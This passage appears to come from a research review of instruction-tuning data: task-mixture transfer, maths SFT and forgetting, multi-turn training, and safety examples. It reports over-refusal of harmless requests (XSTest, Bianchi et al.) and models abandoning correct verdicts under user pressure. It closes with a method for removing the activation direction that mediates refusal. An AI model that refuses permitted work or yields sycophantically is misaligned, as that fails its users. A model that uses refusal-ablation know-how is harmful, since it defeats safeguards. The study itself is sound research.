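Each run trained a model on exactly 6,000 examples, split equally among some of the task types (the sources), and tested it on a type it had not trained on (the target). Adding a source therefore left fewer examples for each of the others. The 751 runs used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. All of these models had already been post-trained, so the results concern further specialisation, not the step from base model to assistant.

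Siboni and Rostami describe the results with an additive model. Accuracy on target $T$ after training on a set of sources $M$ is

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_T$ is a constant for the target, $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't, $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of that source on the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The average effect of all sources on the target is then subtracted from each source's effect, so an effect of +2 means that replacing an average source with this one raises accuracy by two percentage points.

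The table shows these effects for multi-hop questions in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Filling in a blank | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Matching terms | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.1 | +0.7 |
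| Critiques | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Training on definitions helps a model answer multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions makes it worse at definitions. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points in absolute terms, compared with 0.7 points for an average source. The effect of combining sources can be predicted by adding their individual effects. Relative to an average source, definitions raise accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points and critiques lower it by 9.7, so a model trained on both should score 4.4 points lower on those questions than one trained on two average sources.

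Transfer that helps in one direction and hurts in the other is fairly rare, and much less common than transfer that is just stronger in one direction. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the two directions differed clearly in 14 of 28 pairs of tasks, but only three pairs had clearly opposite signs. For Mistral, the figures were 13 and four.

### Why the number of tasks explains so little

Earlier research found that scores on unseen tasks rise as the number of training tasks grows. Siboni and Rostami prove that data of this kind cannot support the conclusion that variety itself helps and that developers should add every task they have.

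Suppose that every task in the mixture brings a bonus $\gamma$ in addition to its own effect. With $d$ tasks, predicted accuracy is

$$\mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \gamma d$$

But $d$ is just the number of sources in the mixture, which is the sum of the $z_S$. Substituting that sum for $d$ gives

$$\mu_T + \sum_S (\beta_{S \to T} + \gamma)\, z_S$$

The bonus and the individual effect appear only as a sum. Raising $\gamma$ by one point and lowering every $\beta$ by one point leaves all predictions the same, so no amount of data can tell the two apart. Here is an invented case with two tasks, A and B:

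| Mixture | A adds 3, B subtracts 1, no bonus | A adds 2, B subtracts 2, bonus of 1 per task |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | +3 | 2 + 1 = +3 |
| B alone | −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| A and B | +2 | 2 − 2 + 2 = +2 |

Suppose a researcher plots accuracy against the number of tasks. The one-task mixtures average +1 and the two-task mixture reaches +2, so the line rises by one point per task, which is the average of the two effects, +3 and −1. The same holds for any number of tasks if each appears equally often at every mixture size; otherwise the slope is a weighted average. A rising line therefore means that the average task helps, but in this example training on A alone is still the best choice.

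In the actual runs, which sources were in a mixture accounted for 77% of the variation in the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unseen mixtures, while the number of sources accounted for 11%. Allowing pairs of sources to interact raised the 77% to 84%, so the additive model misses a small amount by ignoring these interactions.

*Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested 51 mixtures of five tasks. Programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and mixtures of three worked best with larger ones. Siboni and Rostami point out that this trend could equally mean that the average task becomes more useful as the dataset grows.

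The trend also appears to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that mixing tasks helps when data are scarce, but the experiments were designed differently. Dong and colleagues kept the number of examples for each skill fixed and added examples of other tasks. When the total number of examples is fixed instead, each new task also leaves fewer examples of the existing ones, which does the most harm when there were few to begin with.

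### Dropping a harmful task

Critiques were the most damaging source for multi-hop questions in every model that Siboni and Rostami tested. Replacing an average source with critiques lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points at all five sizes of Qwen3 and by nearly 10 in Mistral. In the 32-billion-parameter model, critiques offset almost all of the gain from the other sources. Its accuracy on multi-hop questions was 20% before this training and 22% after training on all seven other task types.

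Siboni and Rostami then used the measured effects to choose better mixtures, keeping every source whose own effect was positive. For multi-hop questions, they kept definitions, causal explanations, term matching and filling in blanks, and accuracy rose to 34%. When critiques were the target, the untuned model scored 7%, training on everything else gave 8%, and the chosen mixture gave 16%.

They recorded their predictions before training the test models. In eight comparisons between a chosen mixture and the full set, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, whereas a prediction of no difference would have been off by 6.2. Six of the chosen mixtures gave clear gains, the largest 13.8 points. The other two gave small losses that could be due to chance. Mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model also beat the full set in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller models, by 4.4 points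 on average.

Developers often choose training tasks that resemble the target because similarity is easy to measure. For multi-hop questions and critiques on the two larger models, choosing by similarity did 3 to 16 points worse than choosing by measured effect. A similarity score is the same in both directions and has no sign, so it can't show whether a similar task helps or hurts. With five sources allowed, choosing by similarity added critiques to the mixture for multi-hop questions.

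Dropping sources lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by an average of 2.4 points compared with the full set. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a specialised tool, but it is less attractive for a general assistant, which has no single target.

The order of training also mattered, as it did in Dong and colleagues' sequences. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when it trained on critiques and then definitions than when it trained on the same examples in the opposite order. Siboni and Rostami had predicted that training on the more helpful source last would always be better. This held for only one of five pairs of sources, and another pair clearly showed the reverse.

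The study's automatic scoring is a weakness. For open questions, software converts the model's answer and a reference answer by GPT-5-mini into numerical representations of their meaning, and counts the model's answer as correct if the similarity exceeds 0.85. No person judged the answers, and an answer's form could affect its score. When Mistral wrote critiques, 94% of its answers were longer than one sentence after training on the full set, compared with 0.2% after training on the chosen mixture. When only one-sentence answers were compared, the two largest gains barely shrank, but two of the eight effects vanished or reversed.

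The experiments also do not show why one task type harms another. A mixture with fewer sources has more examples from each, so the choice of sources and the number of examples from each changed together. The effects on a second collection, of cancer research abstracts, agreed only weakly with those on the first, and many were too uncertain to interpret because the test set was about a tenth as large.

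Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data, because the effects were similar in Qwen3 and Mistral. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, found more variation between models. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten English datasets. Broad patterns recurred, but two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. Siboni and Rostami used only two model families and one narrow collection of papers, which is probably too little to rule out such differences.

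### Mathematics training and other abilities

If a model trains only on mathematics, nothing in the data exercises its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics affect those abilities. Both models started from the 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 and trained on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3 32B wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

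| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (obeying constraints) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

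Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved mathematics and science but weakened programming and most abilities that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved all six scores. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 publicly available models, although those models differed in many other ways.

To see what had changed, they compared token rankings before and after training, much as Lin and colleagues had done for chat models. When the task was to write a resignation email to a boss, the rankings of 158 tokens shifted in the SFT model's response, including many repetitions of "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT model had learned to write like someone working through a mathematics problem, and it did so for the email too.

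The HaluEval score suggests that some of the other losses come from answers in the wrong form. The test asks for yes-or-no judgements, so guessing should give about 50%. A score of 2.3% is more likely to mean that the scoring software could not find a valid answer than that the model chose the wrong one almost every time. An answer in the wrong form is still a failure for the user, but it should be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

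Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some of this damage is temporary. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3 32B. After one pass through the data, they too saw large gains in mathematics and losses in following instructions. Over eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell, recovered and finally exceeded the base model's. IFEval ended at 68.9, up from the base model's 64.2, and LiveCodeBench at 55.1, up from 37.5. Answers became very long early in training and shortened again as the scores recovered.

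Repetition mattered more than the number of training steps. With the same number of steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave scores of 51.7 on LiveCodeBench and 63.4 on IFEval, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 45.4 and 59.8. However, InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that was weaker at reasoning, did not recover its starting score on IFEval.

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning often also give SFT less data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning commonly uses eight solutions per problem, whereas SFT may use only one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT caught up when it was given as many solutions as reinforcement learning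 had used, about 138,000, even though some 98,000 of them ended in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that these incorrect solutions may still contain useful steps.

The best SFT model did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its training answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on the benefits of reinforcement learning, but not that it can replace it. Some of the measured transfer may again reflect the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 and the model trained on one solution per problem, written by Qwen3 14B, scored 1.1, well below what guessing would give.

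Several recent papers explain forgetting by where the training answers come from. According to a theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. Forgetting under SFT should then depend on how well the teacher model matches the student. In the paper's experiments, Gemma 3 12B forgot much more than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model when both learned from Qwen3 32B. Related research summarised in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) links forgetting to how much training changes a model's output probabilities, and finds that models forget less when the training answers are close to what they would write themselves.

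Forgetting remains a problem in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. The loss is most obvious when a request needs both old and new abilities, such as solving a math problem and writing the answer only in lowercase.

### When a specialised example helps other tasks

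The answers in a dataset can matter more than its subject. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics questions with three kinds of answer. The first included a long search for the solution, with checks and abandoned attempts, followed by a clear write-up. The second was the write-up alone. The third was a short human-written solution, which sometimes left out steps. They also trained a model on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

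| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, search and write-up | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, write-up only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with search | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The short human solutions lowered every score, including the one for mathematics, and nearly halved the programming score. Training on Countdown improved programming and science, though it contains neither, and helped mathematics more than training on real mathematics problems with only the write-up. The procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back probably carried over to these tasks. Training on the write-ups alone gave the best score for following instructions, which doesn't need that procedure, while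 training on Countdown slightly lowered the score.

A model also needs enough ability to use the procedure. Countdown raised InternLM2.5's MATH500 score only from 53.7 to 54.5. When Ren and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models on the long mathematics solutions, the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse, and its answers stayed long. It had apparently copied the length of the solutions without learning how to search.

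Programming examples seem to transfer more widely than mathematics examples. In experiments by Harada and colleagues with 1,000 examples per dataset, two mathematics collections mainly improved mathematics scores, while a coding collection improved scores on coding and a broader range of other tests. Examples from the FLAN datasets lowered most scores but raised the score on a test of factual questions, which resembled the FLAN examples.

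Across datasets, the base model's familiarity with the training text predicted gains better than topic similarity did. Familiarity was measured by how accurately the model could already predict the text. This relationship is a correlation, but it fits the finding that models forget less when trained on answers close to their own. It also fits the conflict between chat and code, where the harm came from examples on similar topics with unfamiliar or inconsistent answers.

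A specialised example is therefore most likely to help with other tasks when its answer demonstrates a procedure that they need and the model can learn. Harm is most likely when the example teaches a form of answer that doesn't suit other tasks and nothing else in training corrects this. Most of the large effects come from training on one or a few kinds of example. Removing all the mathematics from the much broader Tülu 3 mix barely changed scores on other skills, so both the benefits and the harm are probably smaller in a varied mix.

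## Multi-turn examples

Most of the training examples described so far contain one request and one answer, but users often carry on after the first answer. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian dinner and gets a recipe for lasagne. If they then ask whether they can freeze it, the model has to work out what "it" means. If they ask for a starter, that should be vegetarian too, even though they didn't repeat the requirement.

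A conversation can also teach a model to ask for missing information, such as the number of guests, instead of guessing. It can teach the model how to respond to objections too. The model should correct the recipe when a user rightly points out that it serves four instead of six, but hold its position when a user wrongly insists that ordinary pasta is safe for a guest with coeliac disease. The two objections may look similar, so a model trained only on conversations where the user is right could learn to accept every objection.

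### Which answers count in the loss

Here is an invented conversation with four messages. A user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six. The assistant gives a lasagne recipe with quantities for four. The user points out the mistake, and the assistant corrects the quantities. If $A_2$ and $A_4$ are the token positions of the two assistant messages, the developer can compute the loss on either of these sets:

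$$A_{\text{every}} = A_2 \cup A_4 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{last}} = A_4$$

In one example conversation, a user asks for a recipe for six, and the assistant writes one for four, then corrects the quantities in its last answer. If the loss covers both answers, the model learns to correct the quantities, but it also learns to write a recipe for four when someone asks for six. If the flawed recipe has 300 tokens and the correction has 100, weighting every token equally gives the recipe three quarters of the weight. If the loss covers only the last answer, the recipe is still part of the input, but the model isn't trained to write it.

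The second choice ignores good early answers as well as bad ones. Li and colleagues turn each conversation into several examples, one for each answer. This keeps every answer as a target, and it would also let a developer drop a bad one. Bad answers are hard to avoid altogether because users mostly correct an assistant after it has made a mistake, so the conversations that best show how to recover tend to contain answers that a model should not copy.

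### From 30 dialogues to large collections

The first version of LIMA was trained on 1,000 single exchanges. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with it and found that it could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. They then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, added all 30 to the training data, and retrained from the base model. In ten new conversations based on the same prompts, the share of excellent answers rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 answers to 1 in 46.

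Such a large change from 30 examples suggests that the base model could already follow a conversation. The test was small, though, and the two versions did not receive identical follow-up messages. In one published excerpt, the new version also handled an objection badly. It had titled a story about ancient Egypt "Ancient Astronauts", and when the user objected that the story contained no astronauts, it agreed but argued that the title fitted anyway.

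Other developers used far larger collections. Some consisted of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, like those in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation experiments. Others, including UltraChat and Baize, were simulated, with a chatbot writing both sides of each conversation. Shared conversations contain real follow-up questions, but also any mistakes the chatbot made. Simulated conversations are easy to produce in bulk, but their quality depends on how well a model can imitate a user.

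### Requests spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when users supply the details of a request gradually. They cut complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the cut-up version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact in each later message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours instead of the correct five.

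GPT-4o mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model could make several attempts. Laban and colleagues ran 600 requests ten times each on 15 models. The requests covered six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising.

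When a request was split across several messages, models scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Information lost in the splitting explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message. Reasoning models did no better than others. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

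To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues compared the ten scores, $S$, for each request:

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S) \qquad\qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

$P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles, so aptitude describes how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success depended much more on how the conversation happened to go.

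Laban and colleagues found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that answer even after the user contradicted it. Repeating the user's information helped only partly, based on scores from four of the tasks.

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
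| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Even with everything restated at the end, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with the list. The obvious difference is that its own earlier answers were still in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested whether those answers mattered by deleting them on the mathematics problems, and performance partly recovered.

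Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller, because the article describes the new figure as a comparison with the bulleted list, and the original loss on that basis would have been about 36%.

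The size of the loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured a 17% fall when ten models answered factual questions from memory. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use tools, every model scored lower on a second follow-up request than on its opening request. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. The drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone, because the judge did not see tool results from earlier requests and may have treated correctly reused information as unsupported.

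### Training a model to wait

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the fault lies in how users and models interact and not in the models' ability. They reduced the loss by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, start from a similar view but change the model itself, in two stages:

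1. They apply SFT to cut-up mathematics problems. While information is missing, the target answer waits or asks for a specific detail. The final target is a correct solution that the model itself wrote when it saw all the pieces in one message.
2. The model then holds cut-up conversations and writes its own intermediate replies. At the final turn, training moves its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same pieces in one message.

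The loss in the second stage is

$$L = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} D_{\text{JS}}\left(p_t^{\text{single}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{multi}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of token positions in the final answer, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The intermediate replies affect the final answer but add nothing to the loss, so the model can learn to cope with its own earlier mistakes without learning to repeat them.

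| Mathematics score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a list in one message, before training | 71.5 | 85.0 | 89.4 |
| One piece per message, before training | 44.7 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| One piece per message, after training | 71.7 | 78.7 | 82.4 |

On Llama, the SFT stage alone reached 55.6, about two fifths of the way to the single-message score. The model learned to wait, but it waited too often. When the second stage used prewritten intermediate replies instead of the model's own, the score was 60.0. Much of the remaining gain therefore came from the model practising on its own conversations, which ordinary SFT data can't provide.

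The trained models still answered complete requests about as well as before, except for a 3-billion-parameter model, which lost 7.6 points on the bulleted lists. After brief further training on the final answers, the models also did much better on cut-up database and tool-use requests. But the test has only about 100 mathematics problems, and its conversations have the same structure as the training data. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and waiting when information is missing. This raised performance on Laban and colleagues' benchmark from 62.6% to 75.1%.

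### Holding a position

A model that relies too heavily on its first answer may still abandon it when a user objects. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) looked for the origin of this behaviour by testing 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development, spanning early pretraining to release. They wrote a verdict into the assistant's message, for example that an action was morally wrong, and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

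In most model lines, the tendency to yield to disagreement was present before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after midtraining introduced instruction data. Later training lowered the effect slightly in the Instruct version and raised it slightly in the reasoning version. In Apertus 8B, however, SFT raised the effect from 10 points to 27.

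Post-training more clearly influenced which questions a model gave way on. The pattern after SFT partly predicted the released model's, and the pattern after DPO predicted most of it. Giving way was not always a mistake, because Huang and Cai planted each verdict both ways and some reversals corrected a wrong verdict. They did not vary the number of multi-turn examples, so the results don't show whether adding conversations in which the assistant rightly stands firm would help.

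### Choosing conversations to train on

Large collections contain many conversations that would teach bad habits. In a set of bank customer-service chats, Li and colleagues found later answers that drifted off the topic, long stretches of small talk at the end and replies that ignored the requested format. Their selection method, published in April 2026, scores whole conversations:

1. Software converts each user message into a numerical representation of its meaning and averages these into one point per conversation.
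2. It sorts the conversations into 1,000 clusters of similar points.
3. Within each cluster, it repeatedly picks the conversation with the highest value of $0.5s - 0.5r$, where $s$ is its similarity to the cluster's centre and $r$ its similarity to the closest conversation already picked. It keeps half of the cluster.
4. A small language model rates from 0 to 2 how well the form of each answer suits the question, for example whether a request for instructions gets steps. The software discards conversations that average below 1.
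5. The same model lists the people, places and things in each message. The software uses these to score the remaining conversations and takes the best from each cluster, up to 10,000 in total.

The score for one answer in the last step is

$$e_t = \frac{|E_t \cap Q_{\le t}|}{|E_t|} + \frac{|E_t \setminus E_{<t}|}{|E_t|}$$

$E_t$ is the set of items in the answer, $Q_{\le t}$ the items the user has mentioned so far, and $E_{<t}$ the items in earlier answers. The first fraction rewards staying on the user's topic, and the second rewards adding something new. An answer with four items, one mentioned by the user and three absent from earlier answers, scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

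Li and colleagues also used two benchmarks besides the test of goal-directed conversation described earlier. On these, an AI judge scored models out of ten, and those trained on the chosen Baize conversations scored 0.06 to 0.20 points higher than those trained on random ones. Their selection method came first on most measures, but by small margins. On one benchmark, training on random conversations raised Qwen3 8B's score from 6.68 to 8.31, and selecting the conversations added another 0.13.

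It is also unclear how much the method depends on conversational structure. Its first step averages the user's messages, which discards their order. When Li and colleagues shuffled the exchanges within the chosen conversations, their measure of consistency between turns fell only from 0.599 to 0.596. By that measure, most later exchanges in the training data depended little on earlier ones.

### Multi-turn data after SFT

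Ettinger and colleagues' multi-turn preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct consist of 5,000 prompts from self-talk and 5,000 with synthetic context. In the SFT mix, 42.3% of the 200,000 simulated tool-use examples also have several user messages, but these mainly teach the model to call tools.

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of multi-turn chat, self-talk and synthetic context, and tests their effects. In self-talk, a model also plays the user, who changes an instruction, asks for clarification or builds on something the assistant said. For synthetic context, GPT-4.1 writes paraphrases of an existing request or questions related to it, and software places these before the request as earlier turns. Because the original request comes last, developers can reuse existing pairs of better and worse answers to it.

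The benchmark compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request asked alone. A win rate below 50% means the conversation made the model's answers worse. The table shows results for Olmo 3 7B, with IFEval and MMLU as checks on single-turn performance.

| Training | Win rate against own single-turn answer | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
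| SFT, then 10,000 synthetic-context chats | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT and DPO, no multi-turn preference data | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| SFT and DPO, with 20,000 chats of both kinds | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Multi-turn chats helped at either stage, but only the extra SFT lowered the other scores. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more on the quality of the model that wrote the answers. The order of training may also have contributed, because they trained on the new chats after the main mix instead of including them in it. Experiments by Dong and colleagues showed that training in sequence like this can make a model lose earlier skills.

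Synthetic-context chats did slightly better than an equal number of chats of both kinds, but this doesn't mean that self-talk is less useful in general. Every request in the benchmark makes sense alone, so a model can do well by ignoring earlier messages. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model has learned to resolve a reference or remember a constraint, which self-talk is better suited to teach.

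### Long conversations

Graf and colleagues limited their conversations to eight user messages and about 4,700 tokens to avoid also testing how well models handle long inputs. Laban and colleagues used at most eight pieces in their test of different splits, and conversations in Chen and colleagues' test averaged just over five exchanges. Li and colleagues looked separately at answers after the tenth exchange and found that their method kept a small lead in mentioning the right people and things. However, their benchmark has only 130 conversations, averaging 7.3 exchanges.

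These experiments provide little evidence about conversations with dozens of messages, where an instruction may be far back, multi-turn safety training may matter more, and the assistant's persona may change. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 ablations described earlier also don't separate multi-turn examples from the rest of the SFT mix, so they can't show how many multi-turn examples a general assistant needs or which kinds help most.

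The simulated users are also unusually cooperative. In Laban and colleagues' test, they never change their minds, and they always eventually give the model everything it needs. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at a harder test, in which users gave false numbers and corrected them later. Their trained Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate with these users as with cooperative ones.

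## Safety examples and how refusals are learned

Some users ask for help with theft, harassment or breaking into computers, and a model that has only learned to follow requests will often give it. Safety examples have to teach the model how to decline such requests and also when to decline, which is harder. Refusing requests that are safe to answer is called over-refusal.

### What the example answer should be

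Developers first have to decide what the model should write. The table shows four options for an invented request, "How do thieves steal cars with keyless entry?"

| Target | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Says that it can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines, and explains that the methods could help someone steal a car. |
| Partial help | Explains in outline that thieves extend the range of the key's signal, but leaves out equipment and steps. |
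| Safest useful answer | Gives the same outline, then covers what an owner probably needs, such as a shielded pouch for the key. |

A flat refusal is easy to write and check, but it is useless to someone with a legitimate concern, such as a worried car owner. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), research has been moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, partly because training on refusals can teach a model little more than a habit of apologising.

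Safety examples with poorly written answers can be worse than none. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that some answers in the Tülu 2 mix began with a refusal and then complied. A Llama 2 7B model trained on that mix gave harmful answers to 20.8% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test. The rate rose to 59.1% when the researchers removed every example containing a refusal, and to 66.0% when they then added three public collections of safety data.

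Two of those collections consist of paired answers, one better than the other. The researchers suspect that the better answer was often still poor, and so a bad one to imitate. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from one of the collections, in which a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to rob a shop and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from shops.

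### A few hundred examples

Bianchi and colleagues measured how much safety data a model needs. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, including scores on BoolQ, which tests reading, and PIQA, which tests common sense.

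| Safety examples | Share of mix | Effect on refusals | BoolQ | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44 of 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | Harmfulness began to fall | 76.9 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 500 | 2.4% | Harmfulness fell substantially | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | Harmfulness stayed low | 77.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | The model over-refused more than half of 50 safe questions | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

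A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training mix, were enough to make the model much safer on direct requests, with no measurable loss elsewhere. With 2,000, the model became much more likely to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training set had too few of these questions. They did not test disguised requests, and they expected experts to find ways around the refusals.

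Models also learned to refuse partly based on how a request was worded. Those trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed harmful instructions more often than those trained on the same requests worded as instructions.

### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe questions of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts. Each counterpart changes the safe question as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in video games. A model needs to do well on both sets, because refusing everything or refusing nothing would give a perfect score on one of them.

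| Model | Fully refused safe questions | Partly refused safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system message | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, no system message | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system message | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system message | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral had a low refusal rate without a system message, but it complied with even the most unsafe questions. These models are from 2023, and Llama 2's refusal rates are far from typical of current models, but developers still use the test.

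Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words or phrases. This explanation fits a partial refusal in which a model first warns against killing time at an airport and then suggests ways to pass it. It fits less well when a model picks up on the harmless context and still refuses. For example, when asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it could not advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

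Removing the system message cut full refusals by nearly two thirds without any retraining. A model's general readiness to refuse can therefore change considerably while its understanding of a request stays the same.

### The internal basis of refusal

Research on the internal workings of chat models helps explain this. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes averaging these over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other:

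$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $r$ is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can remove it from any activation $h$ while the model is running:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

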